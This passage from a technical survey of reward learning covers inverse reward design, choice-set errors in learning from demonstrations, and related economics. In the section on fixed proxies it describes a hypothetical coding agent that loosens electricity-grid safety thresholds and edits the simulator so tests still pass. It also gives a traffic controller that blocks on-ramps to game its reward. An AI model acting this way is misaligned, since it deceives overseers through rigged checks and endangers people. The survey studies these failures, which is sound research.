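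Risk aversion can also make the robot miss good outcomes. If the unfamiliar patch had been a pot of gold worth 10, the robot would have made the same calculation and gone round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the robot will have to use the posterior to ask the designer questions.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) also plan for the worst case in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, but they define the plausible reward functions without a model of the designer. Their set contains every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy on the states and actions that a known reference policy visits. The correlation does not constrain rewards elsewhere, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad, whereas in IRD the prior limits how bad lava can be. Their guarantee applies only to policies that stay within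 the states and actions the reference policy visits. In five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method that optimises the proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and risk-averse planning, one for each approximation of the normaliser. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

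In the two simpler versions, the robot had a ready-made feature for each type of terrain. One version tested side effects by adding lava, a fourth terrain absent from training. The other tested reward hacking with the two sensors, and lava resembled the target on one and grass on the other. IRD made the robot less likely to enter lava in both versions, so one inference method reduced two failures that designers usually treat as separate problems.

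The harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, each cell produced a random observation of 50 numbers whose mean and spread depended on the terrain. The simulated designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had not considered lava. In one version, the proxy was a linear regression from the raw observations to those rewards, fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. Lava produces observations unlike any of these, so the regression gives it an arbitrary value. But many other sets of 50 weights would have produced the same behaviour in training, including some that heavily penalise lava. IRD kept the robot off the lava about as well as in the simpler versions.

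In the other version, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attached the rewards to the labels. All the methods did worse. With several lava cells on a map, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as the target. Inference was also harder for IRD because it used behaviour planned on the labelled terrain, and the labels are not a linear function of the observations. This matters in practice because attaching rewards to a classifier's output is a common way to build a robot.

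The designers in these experiments were all simulated, and their mistakes were mostly omissions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that IRD needs a prior that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. If the features had been the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no linear reward function would have approximated the true one well.

### The proxies a designer could have written

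The set R̃ is an implicit choice set, and a small case shows how much depends on it.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice using a program that buys flights. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The table gives the rewards for three hypothetical flights under Alice's true preferences and under two alternatives.

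| Flight | True preferences | If she did not mind layovers | If she did not mind nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6, layover, overnight | −14 | −9 | −11 |
| $7, nonstop, overnight | −10 | −10 | −7 |
| $8, layover, daytime | −13 | −8 | −13 |

Suppose the settings page lets Alice penalise price and night flights but has no option for layovers. She can write a proxy that penalises only price, which leads to the $6 flight, or one that penalises both, which leads to the $8 flight. She picks the second. Both flights have a layover, so her choice is no evidence about whether she dislikes layovers. At β = 1 she would make this choice 73% of the time either way, so a learner that starts with a 50% probability that she dislikes layovers stays at 50%.

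Now suppose the learner assumes that Alice could also have penalised layovers, when in fact she had no setting for it. The choice set gains a third proxy, which selects the $7 flight. If Alice disliked layovers, she would nearly always have written that proxy, so the learner wrongly lowers the probability that she dislikes them from 50% to about 7%.

The assumed set can also leave out proxies that the designer considered and rejected, in which case the learner misses what those rejections reveal. Even a set that allows exactly the right behaviours can mislead the learner, because a behaviour that many proxies produce gets more weight in the normaliser than one that only a few produce. Engineers can put weights only on features they have built, and they probably try only a small fraction of the possible weightings. A learner that integrates over all possible weights therefore assumes they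 searched far more thoroughly than they probably did.

### One environment at a time

Alice's proxy had to work on all her test maps at once. Anyone who has tuned a reward function this way knows the frustration of fixing one map and breaking another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. They assume that each proxy depends only on the true reward function and its own environment, so the learner can multiply the likelihoods:

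$$P(w \mid \text{all } N \text{ proxies}) \propto P(w)\, L_1(w)\, L_2(w) \cdots L_N(w)$$

Here L₁(w) is the IRD likelihood of the first proxy in the first environment, and so on. Ratner and colleagues approximate each normaliser with sampled proxies, as before, but the robot plans with the posterior mean of w.

They tested this on people recruited online. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to set the reward weights for five grid maps. In another, 60 participants set them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Each participant designed rewards jointly for all the environments and separately for each one. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

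Some of that gain might have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the task, so Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the jointly designed proxies. In the grid study this reduced the proxies' regret, which is evidence that IRD helps with reward functions written by real people, but separate design still did better.

In further studies with the grid maps, separate design had the clearest advantage when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types per map, the trade-offs were trivial with either method, and with all five, each separate proxy was about as hard to write as a joint one. Separate design saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Proxies took longer to tune on maps where few reward functions gave the desired path, but they led to lower regret because a proxy that succeeds on such a map rules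 out more alternatives.

All these studies showed participants the path the robot should take and asked them to reproduce it. This made regret measurable, but gave participants no chance to forget something important, as Alice forgot lava. The studies are good evidence that people find small design problems easier, but they provide little evidence about whether IRD catches the omissions it was invented to catch.

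Multiplying likelihoods also relies on each one being correct. If the model of the designer is wrong, each of two proxies can seem to rule out the reward functions that best explain the other. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study two reward functions that conflict in this way and propose a version of IRD that falls back on a broader distribution over reward functions. A broader distribution makes the robot more cautious but gives it less information to act on, and their method balanced caution against informativeness well in theory and in a toy environment.

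### Offering the designer a short list

Mindermann and colleagues make the implicit choice set explicit. In their active version of IRD, the program shows Alice a handful of reward functions, and she picks the best one for the training environment. The normaliser becomes a sum over that handful. The program can do all the planning in advance, because the behaviour a proxy produces doesn't depend on which reward function is the true one.

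A short list of proxies can also reveal preferences that a free choice would not. In the three-flight example, if Alice can penalise whatever she likes, she writes the proxy that buys the $7 flight, which is best for her. That flight would also be best if she didn't mind flying overnight, so the probability that she does mind barely moves, from 50% to 49%. Suppose instead that the program already accounts for layovers and offers her only the proxies that buy the $6 and $8 flights. Without her favourite option, she has to compare two flights she would not otherwise have picked. She chooses the $8 flight, and the probability that she minds flying overnight rises to 86%.

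A perfectly rational designer who chooses freely from n proxy reward functions can give at most n different answers. Repeated choices between pairs can reveal the designer's complete ranking of the proxies, and there are up to n! possible rankings. In simulations, full IRD led to lower regret in new environments after the first question, but randomly chosen short lists did better after as few as five. Choosing questions by how much information they were expected to provide reduced regret further.

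In another kind of question, the program fixes most of the weights and Alice sets the remaining one or two. With such questions, the program could learn a true reward function that depended on interactions between features, even though every proxy it offered was a weighted sum of features. When Mindermann and colleagues made the program wrongly assume that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident but still had high regret in the test environments.

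The simulated designers answered according to the same Boltzmann model that the learner assumed, with the same β. Mindermann and colleagues planned user studies to test whether people choose more accurately from a short list. They also acknowledge that no list of proxies helps with lava if the training environment has none, because all the proxies then behave identically with respect to it.

### Proposing the next test

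The learner can find out how the designer wants a robot to treat lava only if a test environment contains lava. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the learner proposes the environments. After the designer writes each proxy reward function, the learner updates its posterior, searches a large collection of possible environments for the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and asks the designer to write a reward function that works there. Designers ordinarily come across such environments by accident, sometimes after the robot is already in use.

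They tried this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than proposing random scenes or the most crowded ones. The informative scenes often looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Crowded scenes tended to repeat difficulties the designer had already dealt with.

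He and Dragan then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who produced 36 reward designs. There was no known true reward function this time, so they counted violations such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road. The proposed scenes led to the fewest violations in new environments. Some of the scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures involved no rule violations, so a search for violations would have overlooked them. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided hitting another.

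The method requires a lot of computation. If the learner represents its posterior by 1,000 samples and considers 100 environments, it has to solve 100,000 planning problems before each proposal. It can also only propose environments from the collection it searches. If a driving simulator has no ice, the method will never propose an icy road, so the designer still has to at least think of including ice in the simulator.

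### When the proxy fails in training too

All these methods assume that the proxy works reasonably well in the environment it was written for. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) object that this is often false, including in the benchmarks they use. In one of their examples, a traffic controller rewarded for the average speed of the cars can score well by keeping new cars from joining the motorway. If IRD assumed that a competent designer wrote this proxy, it would treat the blocked on-ramps as evidence that the designer wanted them blocked. A lower β would weaken that conclusion but not reverse it.

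Their alternative keeps the proxy and learns a correction to add to it. People compare trajectories from a policy trained on the proxy with trajectories from a safe reference policy. Where a comparison contradicts the proxy, the method prefers to lower the reward of the rejected trajectory rather than raise the reward of the preferred one, on the assumption that most faulty proxies give too much reward to bad behaviour. It matched or beat all the other methods they tested, including learning a reward function from comparisons alone. However, the comparisons were simulated, so the experiments did not test the method's own model of how people make them.

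A proxy can also fail because the designer misjudges the robot. The agent model in IRD represents what the designer expects the robot to do, and the learner needs this model. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces bad proxies to designers' mistaken beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to work out what a reward function will lead to. A designer who has watched the robot in training will have corrected many of those beliefs, unlike one who writes the reward function first and leaves the training to others.

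### How much a fixed proxy can carry

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a very capable agent that maximises a proxy fixed before the agent learns about its environment. They prove that, under their conditions, the agent stays above a safety threshold only if the proxy contains a vast amount of information about the true reward function. The minimum number of bits is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the best chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. If that chance is one in a million, the proxy has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes so that the agent can reach one of them.

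In one illustration of the danger of hand-written reward functions, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

Marklund and colleagues do not discuss IRD, but their result bears on it. Inference can't add information about the designer's wishes that was in neither the proxy nor the prior. The same limit applies if a robot reduces its posterior to one reward function, such as the average, and maximises that. But the theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. This assumption fails in Lavaland, where a single weight sets the value of every lava cell. Marklund and colleagues respond to this kind of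 objection by grouping similar outcomes, and find that this grouping helps little if each group is as hard to reach as a single outcome. Much therefore depends on whether a few features can capture what people care about. IRD also needs a prior for which this is true.

They suggest limiting the agent's capabilities or letting it keep learning about preferences while it acts, partly by asking questions. IRD's inventors had also expected that asking the designer questions would be essential. A robot can ask good questions only if it tracks its own uncertainty. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that the Bayesian inference methods then available could not do this for systems advanced enough to pose a threat.

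## What goes wrong when the machine assumes the wrong set of options?

A learner that uses demonstrations, corrections or hand-written reward functions must make an assumption about what else the person could have done. Two papers study what happens when that assumption is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should assume a large choice set, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one. They also disagree about whether assuming too many options makes a learner overconfident or underconfident.

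### Five ways to get the set wrong

Freedman and colleagues classify the errors by whether the learner leaves out options the person had, adds options the person lacked, or does both. They also classify them by whether the person could choose the best option, meaning the one with the highest true reward in either the person's set or the learner's.

One error is easy to notice. If the person does something outside the assumed set, the learner has just watched something it took to be impossible, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on some safe behaviour. They therefore study only cases in which the person's choice lies in both sets. That leaves five classes, shown here with the regret they measured:

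| Class | The learner's error | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Adds options | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Adds options | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

There is no B1, because if the learner only leaves options out, the best option across both sets must be one the person had. The coffee and peanut examples both belong to B2, because the learner counted an option the person didn't have. The joystick user couldn't keep the cup upright, and the shopper didn't see the cheaper packet.

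The numbers come from four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and an episode lasts at most 35 steps. Each square contains an amount of lava between 0 and 1. The learner knows the goal has a weight of 2, and has to infer the weight on lava and the reward or cost of each step. For each grid, the researchers listed every demonstration that would be optimal under at least one candidate reward function. They then drew six pairs of random subsets from this list for each class, with one subset in each pair for the person and one for the learner. This makes 24 cases per class across the four grids.

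In each case the simulated person gave the best demonstration in their set. The learner computed one posterior with the person's actual set and another with the wrong set, then planned with the average reward function under each. Regret here is the true reward lost by using the wrong set instead of the right one, so it is negative when the wrong set helps.

The median regret was zero in every class, which suggests that the wrong set often changed the learner's beliefs too little to change its behaviour. The means differ, but most of the differences are too small to support any conclusion. With 24 cases, the standard error of the A1 mean is about 0.10, more than twice the mean. The A2 figures mirror the A1 figures to the last digit, presumably because the A2 cases are the A1 cases with the two sets exchanged, so they add no evidence. The B2 mean has a standard error of 0.13, so it is suggestive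 at best. Even the B3 mean has a standard error of 1.3, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the mean. The B3 cases show that a wrong choice set can be disastrous, but they are weak evidence of how often it is.

### How a choice can teach the opposite of the truth

The worst errors occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set. Suppose a person dislikes both lava and long routes, but can demonstrate only two routes, both long and full of lava. The person picks the one with slightly less lava.

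If the learner's set contains these two routes and some shorter ones with the same amount of lava, the learner correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, since they passed up the route with more of it, but wrongly infers that they like long routes. This is a B2 error. If the set instead omits the route the person rejected, and the chosen route is longer and crosses more lava than anything else in the set, the learner wrongly infers that the person likes both lava and long routes. This is a B3 error, and it happens because the rejected route was the only evidence of what the person was trying to avoid.

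The same thing can happen in the coffee example. A learner that counts all five outcomes gives "upright" a probability of 8%. If it also leaves out the user's option of spilling everything, the probability drops to 2%.

In B2 the learner's set includes everything the person rejected, so if the person had at least two options, the set always contains something worse than the choice. The shopper with the peanuts had only one option, because they noticed only one packet. The learner counted two packets, and by the shopper's own standards the other one was better. The learner therefore gets the shopper's tastes exactly backwards, even though it left nothing out.

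Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random subsets are not a realistic model of how people overlook options, so they also tested one plausible bias. People tend to assume that a route to a goal should end at the goal, whereas for the robot the goal was just one feature among several. In a fifth grid, one good demonstration avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. The simulated person never considered it and instead gave a long demonstration that crossed lava. The learner assumed that the person had considered the better demonstration and rejected it. The person's actual options and the options the learner assumed differed by only this one trajectory, yet the posterior was badly wrong and the regret was 0.666. This is one case in one grid, so the size of the regret means little, but it shows that a plausible human bias can be enough to mislead the learner.

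### When errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a wrong choice set does no harm on average. Let V(C, c) be the true reward a learner earns if it assumes the set C, sees the choice c and acts on its posterior. If the person's set is C₁ and the learner's is C₂, then

$$\text{Regret}(C_1, C_2) = V(C_1, c) - V(C_2, c)$$

Exchanging the two sets reverses the sign of the regret but keeps its size, provided the person would still make the same choice c. Each case in which leaving an option out hurts is then matched by one in which adding it helps equally, so the average regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely to occur one way round as the other.

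A perfectly rational person makes the same choice from either set only if both sets contain that choice and neither contains anything the person would like better. The A classes meet these conditions, but in the B classes the learner's set contains a better option, which the person would have chosen if they had it. A person who makes random mistakes may not make the same choice from both sets even when the conditions are met.

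The condition that the two orders are equally likely is at least as restrictive. A designer who assumes that people can demonstrate anything the robot can do can only err by including options that people don't have. The mirror cases therefore never come up, and the theorem doesn't apply.

The argument also applies to A3 alone, since swapping the sets in an A3 case gives another A3 case. The measured mean of −0.001 is consistent with this. By the same reasoning, if the sampling is symmetric, A3 errors should not make a learner more or less confident on average, so the tendency towards overconfidence that Freedman and colleagues found in that class may be due to chance.

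### The case for assuming too little

Jonnavittula and Losey work with assistive robot arms, whose users may have disabilities that limit what they can do with a joystick. They expect the robot will inevitably get the choice set wrong, and ask whether it should assume too many options or too few.

The proofs assume a perfectly rational person, with β at infinity. The likelihood of the person's choice under each reward function is then 1 if that choice is the best option in the assumed set, and 0 otherwise. Adding options can only change likelihoods from 1 to 0, because the choice then has to be the best of a larger set. So a learner that assumes too many options keeps the same reward functions or fewer, and with equal priors it is at least as confident as it should be. In the worst case, it rules out the true reward function and becomes certain of a wrong one.

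Removing options can only turn zeros into ones, so the learner keeps the true reward function but may also keep others that it should have ruled out. In the worst case, the assumed set contains only the demonstration, and the learner learns nothing.

For a robot arm near a person, learning nothing is plainly better than favouring a wrong reward function. But the guarantee depends on β being infinite, which means the person never makes mistakes. If the person sometimes does, a learner that assumes a small set of options can also end up favouring a wrong reward function, because the options it left out may have been the main evidence against that function.

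A robot might instead wait for the user to reveal their choice set over many demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey show that this would take too long, because a user who is trying to teach the robot rarely demonstrates bad trajectories. If the rewards in the person's set run from 0 to 1, the chance of seeing one particular worst trajectory within N demonstrations is at most

$$1 - \left[\frac{|C| - 2 + e^{\beta}}{|C| - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right]^N$$

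where |C| is the number of options. With two options and β = 5, the chance is at most 29% even after 50 demonstrations.

### Generating alternatives from a demonstration

The user doesn't show the robot the alternatives to a demonstration, so the robot generates them. Jonnavittula and Losey assume that the user could also have given similar or simpler demonstrations, and they generate these in three ways.

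The simplest is to add noise. The robot bends the demonstrated trajectory a little at random, as if the user had pushed the joystick slightly the wrong way. The other two methods work on the user's joystick inputs. Let U be a sequence of inputs u¹, u², and so on, and let g(U) be the trajectory it produces. To find an alternative to the demonstration ξ that takes less effort, the robot solves

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \|U\|_1^2$$

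The first term keeps the new trajectory close to the demonstration, the second favours sequences with few inputs, and λ sets the balance between them. To find an alternative that needs less dexterity, the robot replaces the second term with λ Σ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖², which favours holding the joystick steady. The assumed choice set consists of the user's demonstrations and these imitations of them.

In the coffee example, someone who used fewer or steadier inputs would have tilted the cup further. Compared with these alternatives, the user's demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright, and the robot can then do better than the user.

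This reasoning is weak because it treats any difference between the demonstration and a sloppier version as something the user was trying to achieve and would have liked more of. A user who actually wants to pour out three quarters of the coffee also has to make a deliberate effort, and the robot may conclude that they wanted to spill none.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested the method on simulated people with various values of β in four environments that limited what the person could do. In one, the person steered around lava but could see only a short distance. In two others, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the person could not change their input often. In the last, the person steered three race cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. The learner chose among a short list of hand-written reward functions, and it inferred what the person wanted even though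 their demonstrations were poor. A learner that assumed the person could demonstrate anything was more confident than one given the true choice set, and learners with small sets were less confident, as the theory predicts.

They then asked ten students to teach a robot arm three tasks with a joystick that had only two axes. The students had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion, and carry coffee with an arm that tilted whenever it moved sideways. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The robot that used all three kinds of alternatives estimated the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret than one that used noise alone or one that assumed the student could demonstrate anything, and the students rated it higher. The study was small, and the generator's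 settings, such as λ, need tuning and may depend on the environment.

### Large set or small?

The two papers' findings on regret conflict less than their advice does. Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming a large set of options because this makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. That works if the person could choose the best option. If they couldn't, adding options turns a B3 error into a B2 error, which has a mean regret of 0.228. Assuming only options the person had gives an A1 error instead, with a mean regret of 0.04.

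In the robot-arm study, the researchers made the ideal trajectory impossible to demonstrate, so every user was in the situation where a small set should do better. In the grid results, the large set did better for a person with full control, but by only 0.08, which is well within the noise. Whether the person could actually choose the best option therefore seems enough to explain the two papers' different advice.

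It does not explain the disagreement about confidence. In the grids, adding options tended to make the learner less confident whether or not the person could choose the best one. Jonnavittula and Losey proved the opposite for infinite β and observed it in their simulations.

A finite β could account for some of this. Suppose β = 1 and the person chooses between two options. Under one reward function the options are worth 0 and −1, and under its opposite they are worth 0 and +1. The person picks the option worth 0, so a learner that began with equal priors gives the first reward function a probability of 73%. Adding three copies of the chosen option to the assumed set lowers the likelihood of the choice to 1/(4 + e⁻¹), or 0.229, under the first reward function and to 1/(4 + e), or 0.149, under the other. The learner's probability for the first reward function then drops to 61%. In the proof,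 adding options can't make the learner less confident like this. The effect fades as β grows, and at β = 5 the same copies lower the probability only from 99.3% to 97.4%.

But finite β can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated people in the four environments also had finite β and the large set still produced overconfidence. Which options the learner adds must also matter. Near-copies of the choice weaken the evidence. Options that differ sharply from it, such as a perfectly upright cup, can strengthen the evidence for a wrong conclusion. In the coffee example, they took the learner from 78% confidence in the right answer to 92% confidence in the wrong one. Freedman and colleagues do not report the β their learner used, and their simulated person always chose perfectly while the learner expected mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much of the underconfidence came from β and how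 much from the options.

Which options the learner includes probably matters more than how many. Together, the results suggest that a learner should include the worse options the person certainly had, since these show what the person was avoiding. It should include a better option only if there is some reason to think the person could have chosen it.

### What economists know about leaving options out

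Economists have worried about the same problem for longer, in studies of shoppers and commuters. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, start from a well-known result about the logit model, as economists call the Boltzmann formula. If a researcher includes options that people didn't have, the estimated preferences are generally wrong, even with unlimited data. This mistake is common because researchers often assume that every shopper chose from the same long list of products. However, using only a subset of the options people did have can give correct estimates.

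Subsets can work because the Boltzmann formula has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are present. Daniel McFadden used it in 1978 to study where people choose to live, when there were far too many homes to put in the formula. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set*, restates his result and warns against reading it as a licence to use any subset. Suppose the researcher draws a subset S that includes the person's choice, and let π(S | i) be the probability of drawing S if the person chose i. The estimates are right if the researcher uses

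$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp(\beta r(i) + \ln \pi(S \mid i))}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(\beta r(j) + \ln \pi(S \mid j))}$$

If there are ten options and the researcher keeps the chosen one plus two of the other nine at random, π is 1/36 whichever option the person chose, so the correction cancels out. The correction generally doesn't cancel out if the choice affects which other options get into the subset.

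This gives a way to check alternatives generated from demonstrations. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) compares each demonstration with one randomly bent copy at a time. A random bend is as likely to turn the copy into the demonstration as the demonstration into the copy, so the correction cancels. It doesn't cancel for simplified alternatives. If the user had given the simplified trajectory, the robot would have simplified it further, and the original would almost never have appeared in the set. Applied strictly, the formula then implies that the robot can learn almost nothing from the user's choice. McFadden's result therefore can't justify the small sets in the robot-arm study. Using them requires assuming that these alternatives really were what the user could have done.

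Small option sets also cause problems when the person's preferences determine what goes into them. Carson and Louviere (2015) find that estimating preferences only from the options a consumer considered usually gives biased results, because of sample selection. For example, a shopper may ignore some wines because they are expensive. If the researcher leaves those wines out, the model understates how much the shopper cares about price.

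Guevara studies the shortcut of treating everything a person has chosen before as their choice set. The estimates converge on the truth as the number of people and the number of past choices both grow, if the options and the person's tastes don't change. This is because a Boltzmann-rational person who chooses often enough eventually picks every option.

The shortcut can fail badly when the learner knows few past choices. Suppose many commuters each take the train 73% of the time and the bus otherwise, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1 at β = 1. A learner that knows today's choice and one earlier choice learns only from commuters whose two choices differ, because the others appear to have had a single option. Train then bus is as likely as bus then train, so the learner concludes that commuters are indifferent. With five past choices it estimates a difference of 0.77, and with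 20 it is almost exactly right. Guevara's simulations suggest that five may be enough in some settings, but the method fails in them when the options' attributes vary from one choice to the next.

### Later work with robots

A learner can also have the right choice set and still learn the wrong reward. When a robot's motion is continuous, the learner has to approximate the sum in the denominator, as in inverse reward design. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) compares the usual shortcuts, starting with leaving the sum out. In one example, a person shows a robot whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. Under the "horizontal" reward function every angle scores −5 or less, and under the "vertical" one every angle scores at least −1.6. A learner that leaves out the sum ignores the alternatives and picks the reward function that gives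 the demonstrated angle the higher score, so it picks "vertical" even when the person holds the cup horizontally.

Another shortcut replaces the sum with an average over randomly sampled trajectories, and a third uses only the best trajectory. The average was more accurate at low β, when the person might do almost anything, and the best trajectory was more accurate at high β. Hoegerman and Losey's own method avoids computing the sum. For each candidate reward function, it simulates a demonstration from a person with that reward function and uses the demonstration in a comparison where the sums cancel out. This method was the most accurate with simulated people in three tasks. In a study where ten people corrected a robot arm by hand, it also had the lowest error and regret when the robot took into account that each correction builds on the last.

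All of this assumes the robot knows which trajectories the person could have given. If it doesn't, the third shortcut looks particularly risky, because it compares the person's trajectory with the single best one the robot can follow, and that is often the one a limited user is least able to produce.

Mehta and Losey use generated alternatives without a list of features, training neural networks to score each demonstration above bent copies of it. A correction also provides a real alternative, the robot's original motion, which the person has just rejected. In two simulated tasks with a cup of coffee, their robot had lower regret than others that learned without features, and did about as well as one that knew all the relevant features beforehand. But the simulated people could demonstrate what they wanted, so the tasks did not test whether the method works when a person's limits prevent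 that.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses those limits without modelling the choice set. Its demonstrators are competent but have a poor interface, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time. The method discards the person's actions and scores only the states they passed through. States fewer steps from the end of the demonstration score higher, and the robot's reward is the increase in this score.

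Shortcuts are hard to learn because they pass through states that nobody demonstrated. An earlier version of the approach gave such states a score near zero, which discouraged the robot from exploring them. Li and colleagues instead find stretches of the robot's own attempts that begin and end in states whose scores are reliable, and fill in the scores between them. In a grid where the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, only their method, of the methods tested, discovered the diagonal. On a real arm, the robot picked up an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a robot that imitated the demonstrator's actions.

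This removes limits on how a person moves, but not on what the person can achieve. The method assumes that every demonstration ends in the right state. If the joystick user arrives at the table with three quarters of the coffee gone, the method gives that state the highest score.

### Detecting a wrong set

A learner might detect a problem when none of its candidate reward functions explains the person's behavior well. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer β together with the reward function. If the person seems close to random under every candidate, the robot treats its set of candidates as incomplete and learns less from the person's actions. In their example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down towards the table, but the robot has no feature for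 height above the table. People who used the system rated it significantly better at avoiding unintended learning than one with a fixed β.

Bobu and colleagues designed this check for missing reward functions, and they point out that it can't distinguish a missing reward function from a wrong human model. It can also miss the error. In the coffee example with all five options in the set, a user who always spills 75% looks random under "upright". Under "spill", the same behaviour fits a β of about 2.3, as if the user wanted to spill coffee and was a little careless about it, so the check wouldn't flag a problem. The check works only if no wrong reward function fits the behaviour, and an inflated choice set tends to make one fit.

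Economists have formal tests for particular errors. One, from DeShazo, Cameron and Saenz (2001), *Test of Choice Set Misspecification for Discrete Models of Consumer Choice*, detects whether a researcher has left out relevant substitutes by lumping them together with everything else a person could spend money on. Such omissions can occur even when the researcher shows people the options. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* considers surveys in which people choose among hypothetical products or decline to buy. Someone who declines may be thinking of a real product in a shop that the survey doesn't include. The same could happen when a robot lets a person reject both of the trajectories it offers.

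Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot look for unlikely combinations of choice and choice set, then ask the person what they could have done. It might simply ask whether the user could have held the cup any straighter. The answer would settle the coffee example, but a shopper can't report a packet of peanuts they never noticed.

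## What if many of the options are nearly the same?

A learner can know exactly which options a person had and still go wrong if some of them are nearly identical. The Boltzmann formula gives every option its own term in the denominator. If a robot arm has one path to the left of a laptop and three almost identical paths to the right, the denominator has four terms, while a person probably sees two options. In robotics, every trajectory has any number of near-copies, because the arm can always pass a millimetre further out.

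### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the formula its foundation in the 1950s. Write P(a | C) for the probability that a person picks option a from the choice set C, and P(B | C) for the probability that they pick something from a smaller set B inside C. Luce's choice axiom requires that, for every such B and every a in it,

$$P(a \mid C) = P(a \mid B)\, P(B \mid C)$$

Suppose a diner orders fish from the full menu 40% of the time, and orders sole half the time when the menu has only the fish dishes. The axiom implies that they order sole from the full menu 20% of the time.

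The axiom is equivalent to IIA, or constant odds between any two options, which the Boltzmann rule satisfies because the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{P(a \mid C)}{P(b \mid C)} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a))}{\exp(\beta\, r(b))} = \exp(\beta\,[r(a) - r(b)])$$

Luce also proved the converse. If a person sometimes picks each option in every pair, and the axiom holds, then their choices follow the exponential formula for some assignment of numbers to options. If a person violates IIA, no combination of reward function and fixed β makes the Boltzmann rule fit their choices.

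Luce later called the axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) gives this phrase a precise meaning. It proves that anyone who satisfies the axiom acts as if they first kept only the options that are best by some fixed ranking, then used Luce's formula to choose among them. But sensible people can violate the axiom.

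### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu pointed this out in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using the example of a choice between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The same problem arises with routes. If a left and a right route are equally good, the Boltzmann rule gives each 50%. If we add two near-copies of the right route that are just as good, each of the four gets 25%. The left route's probability has halved, although neither new route is better than the old ones. With 98 copies instead of two, it would drop to 1%. Changing β makes no difference, because all the rewards are equal.

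Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a version with buses. A traveller who doesn't care about colour takes a bus rather than a train 60% of the time, whatever colour the bus is. If offered the train and buses in three colours, they might take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. The Boltzmann rule can't produce this because it has to keep the odds of each bus against the train at 3 to 2, which leaves the train with 2/11, or 18%.

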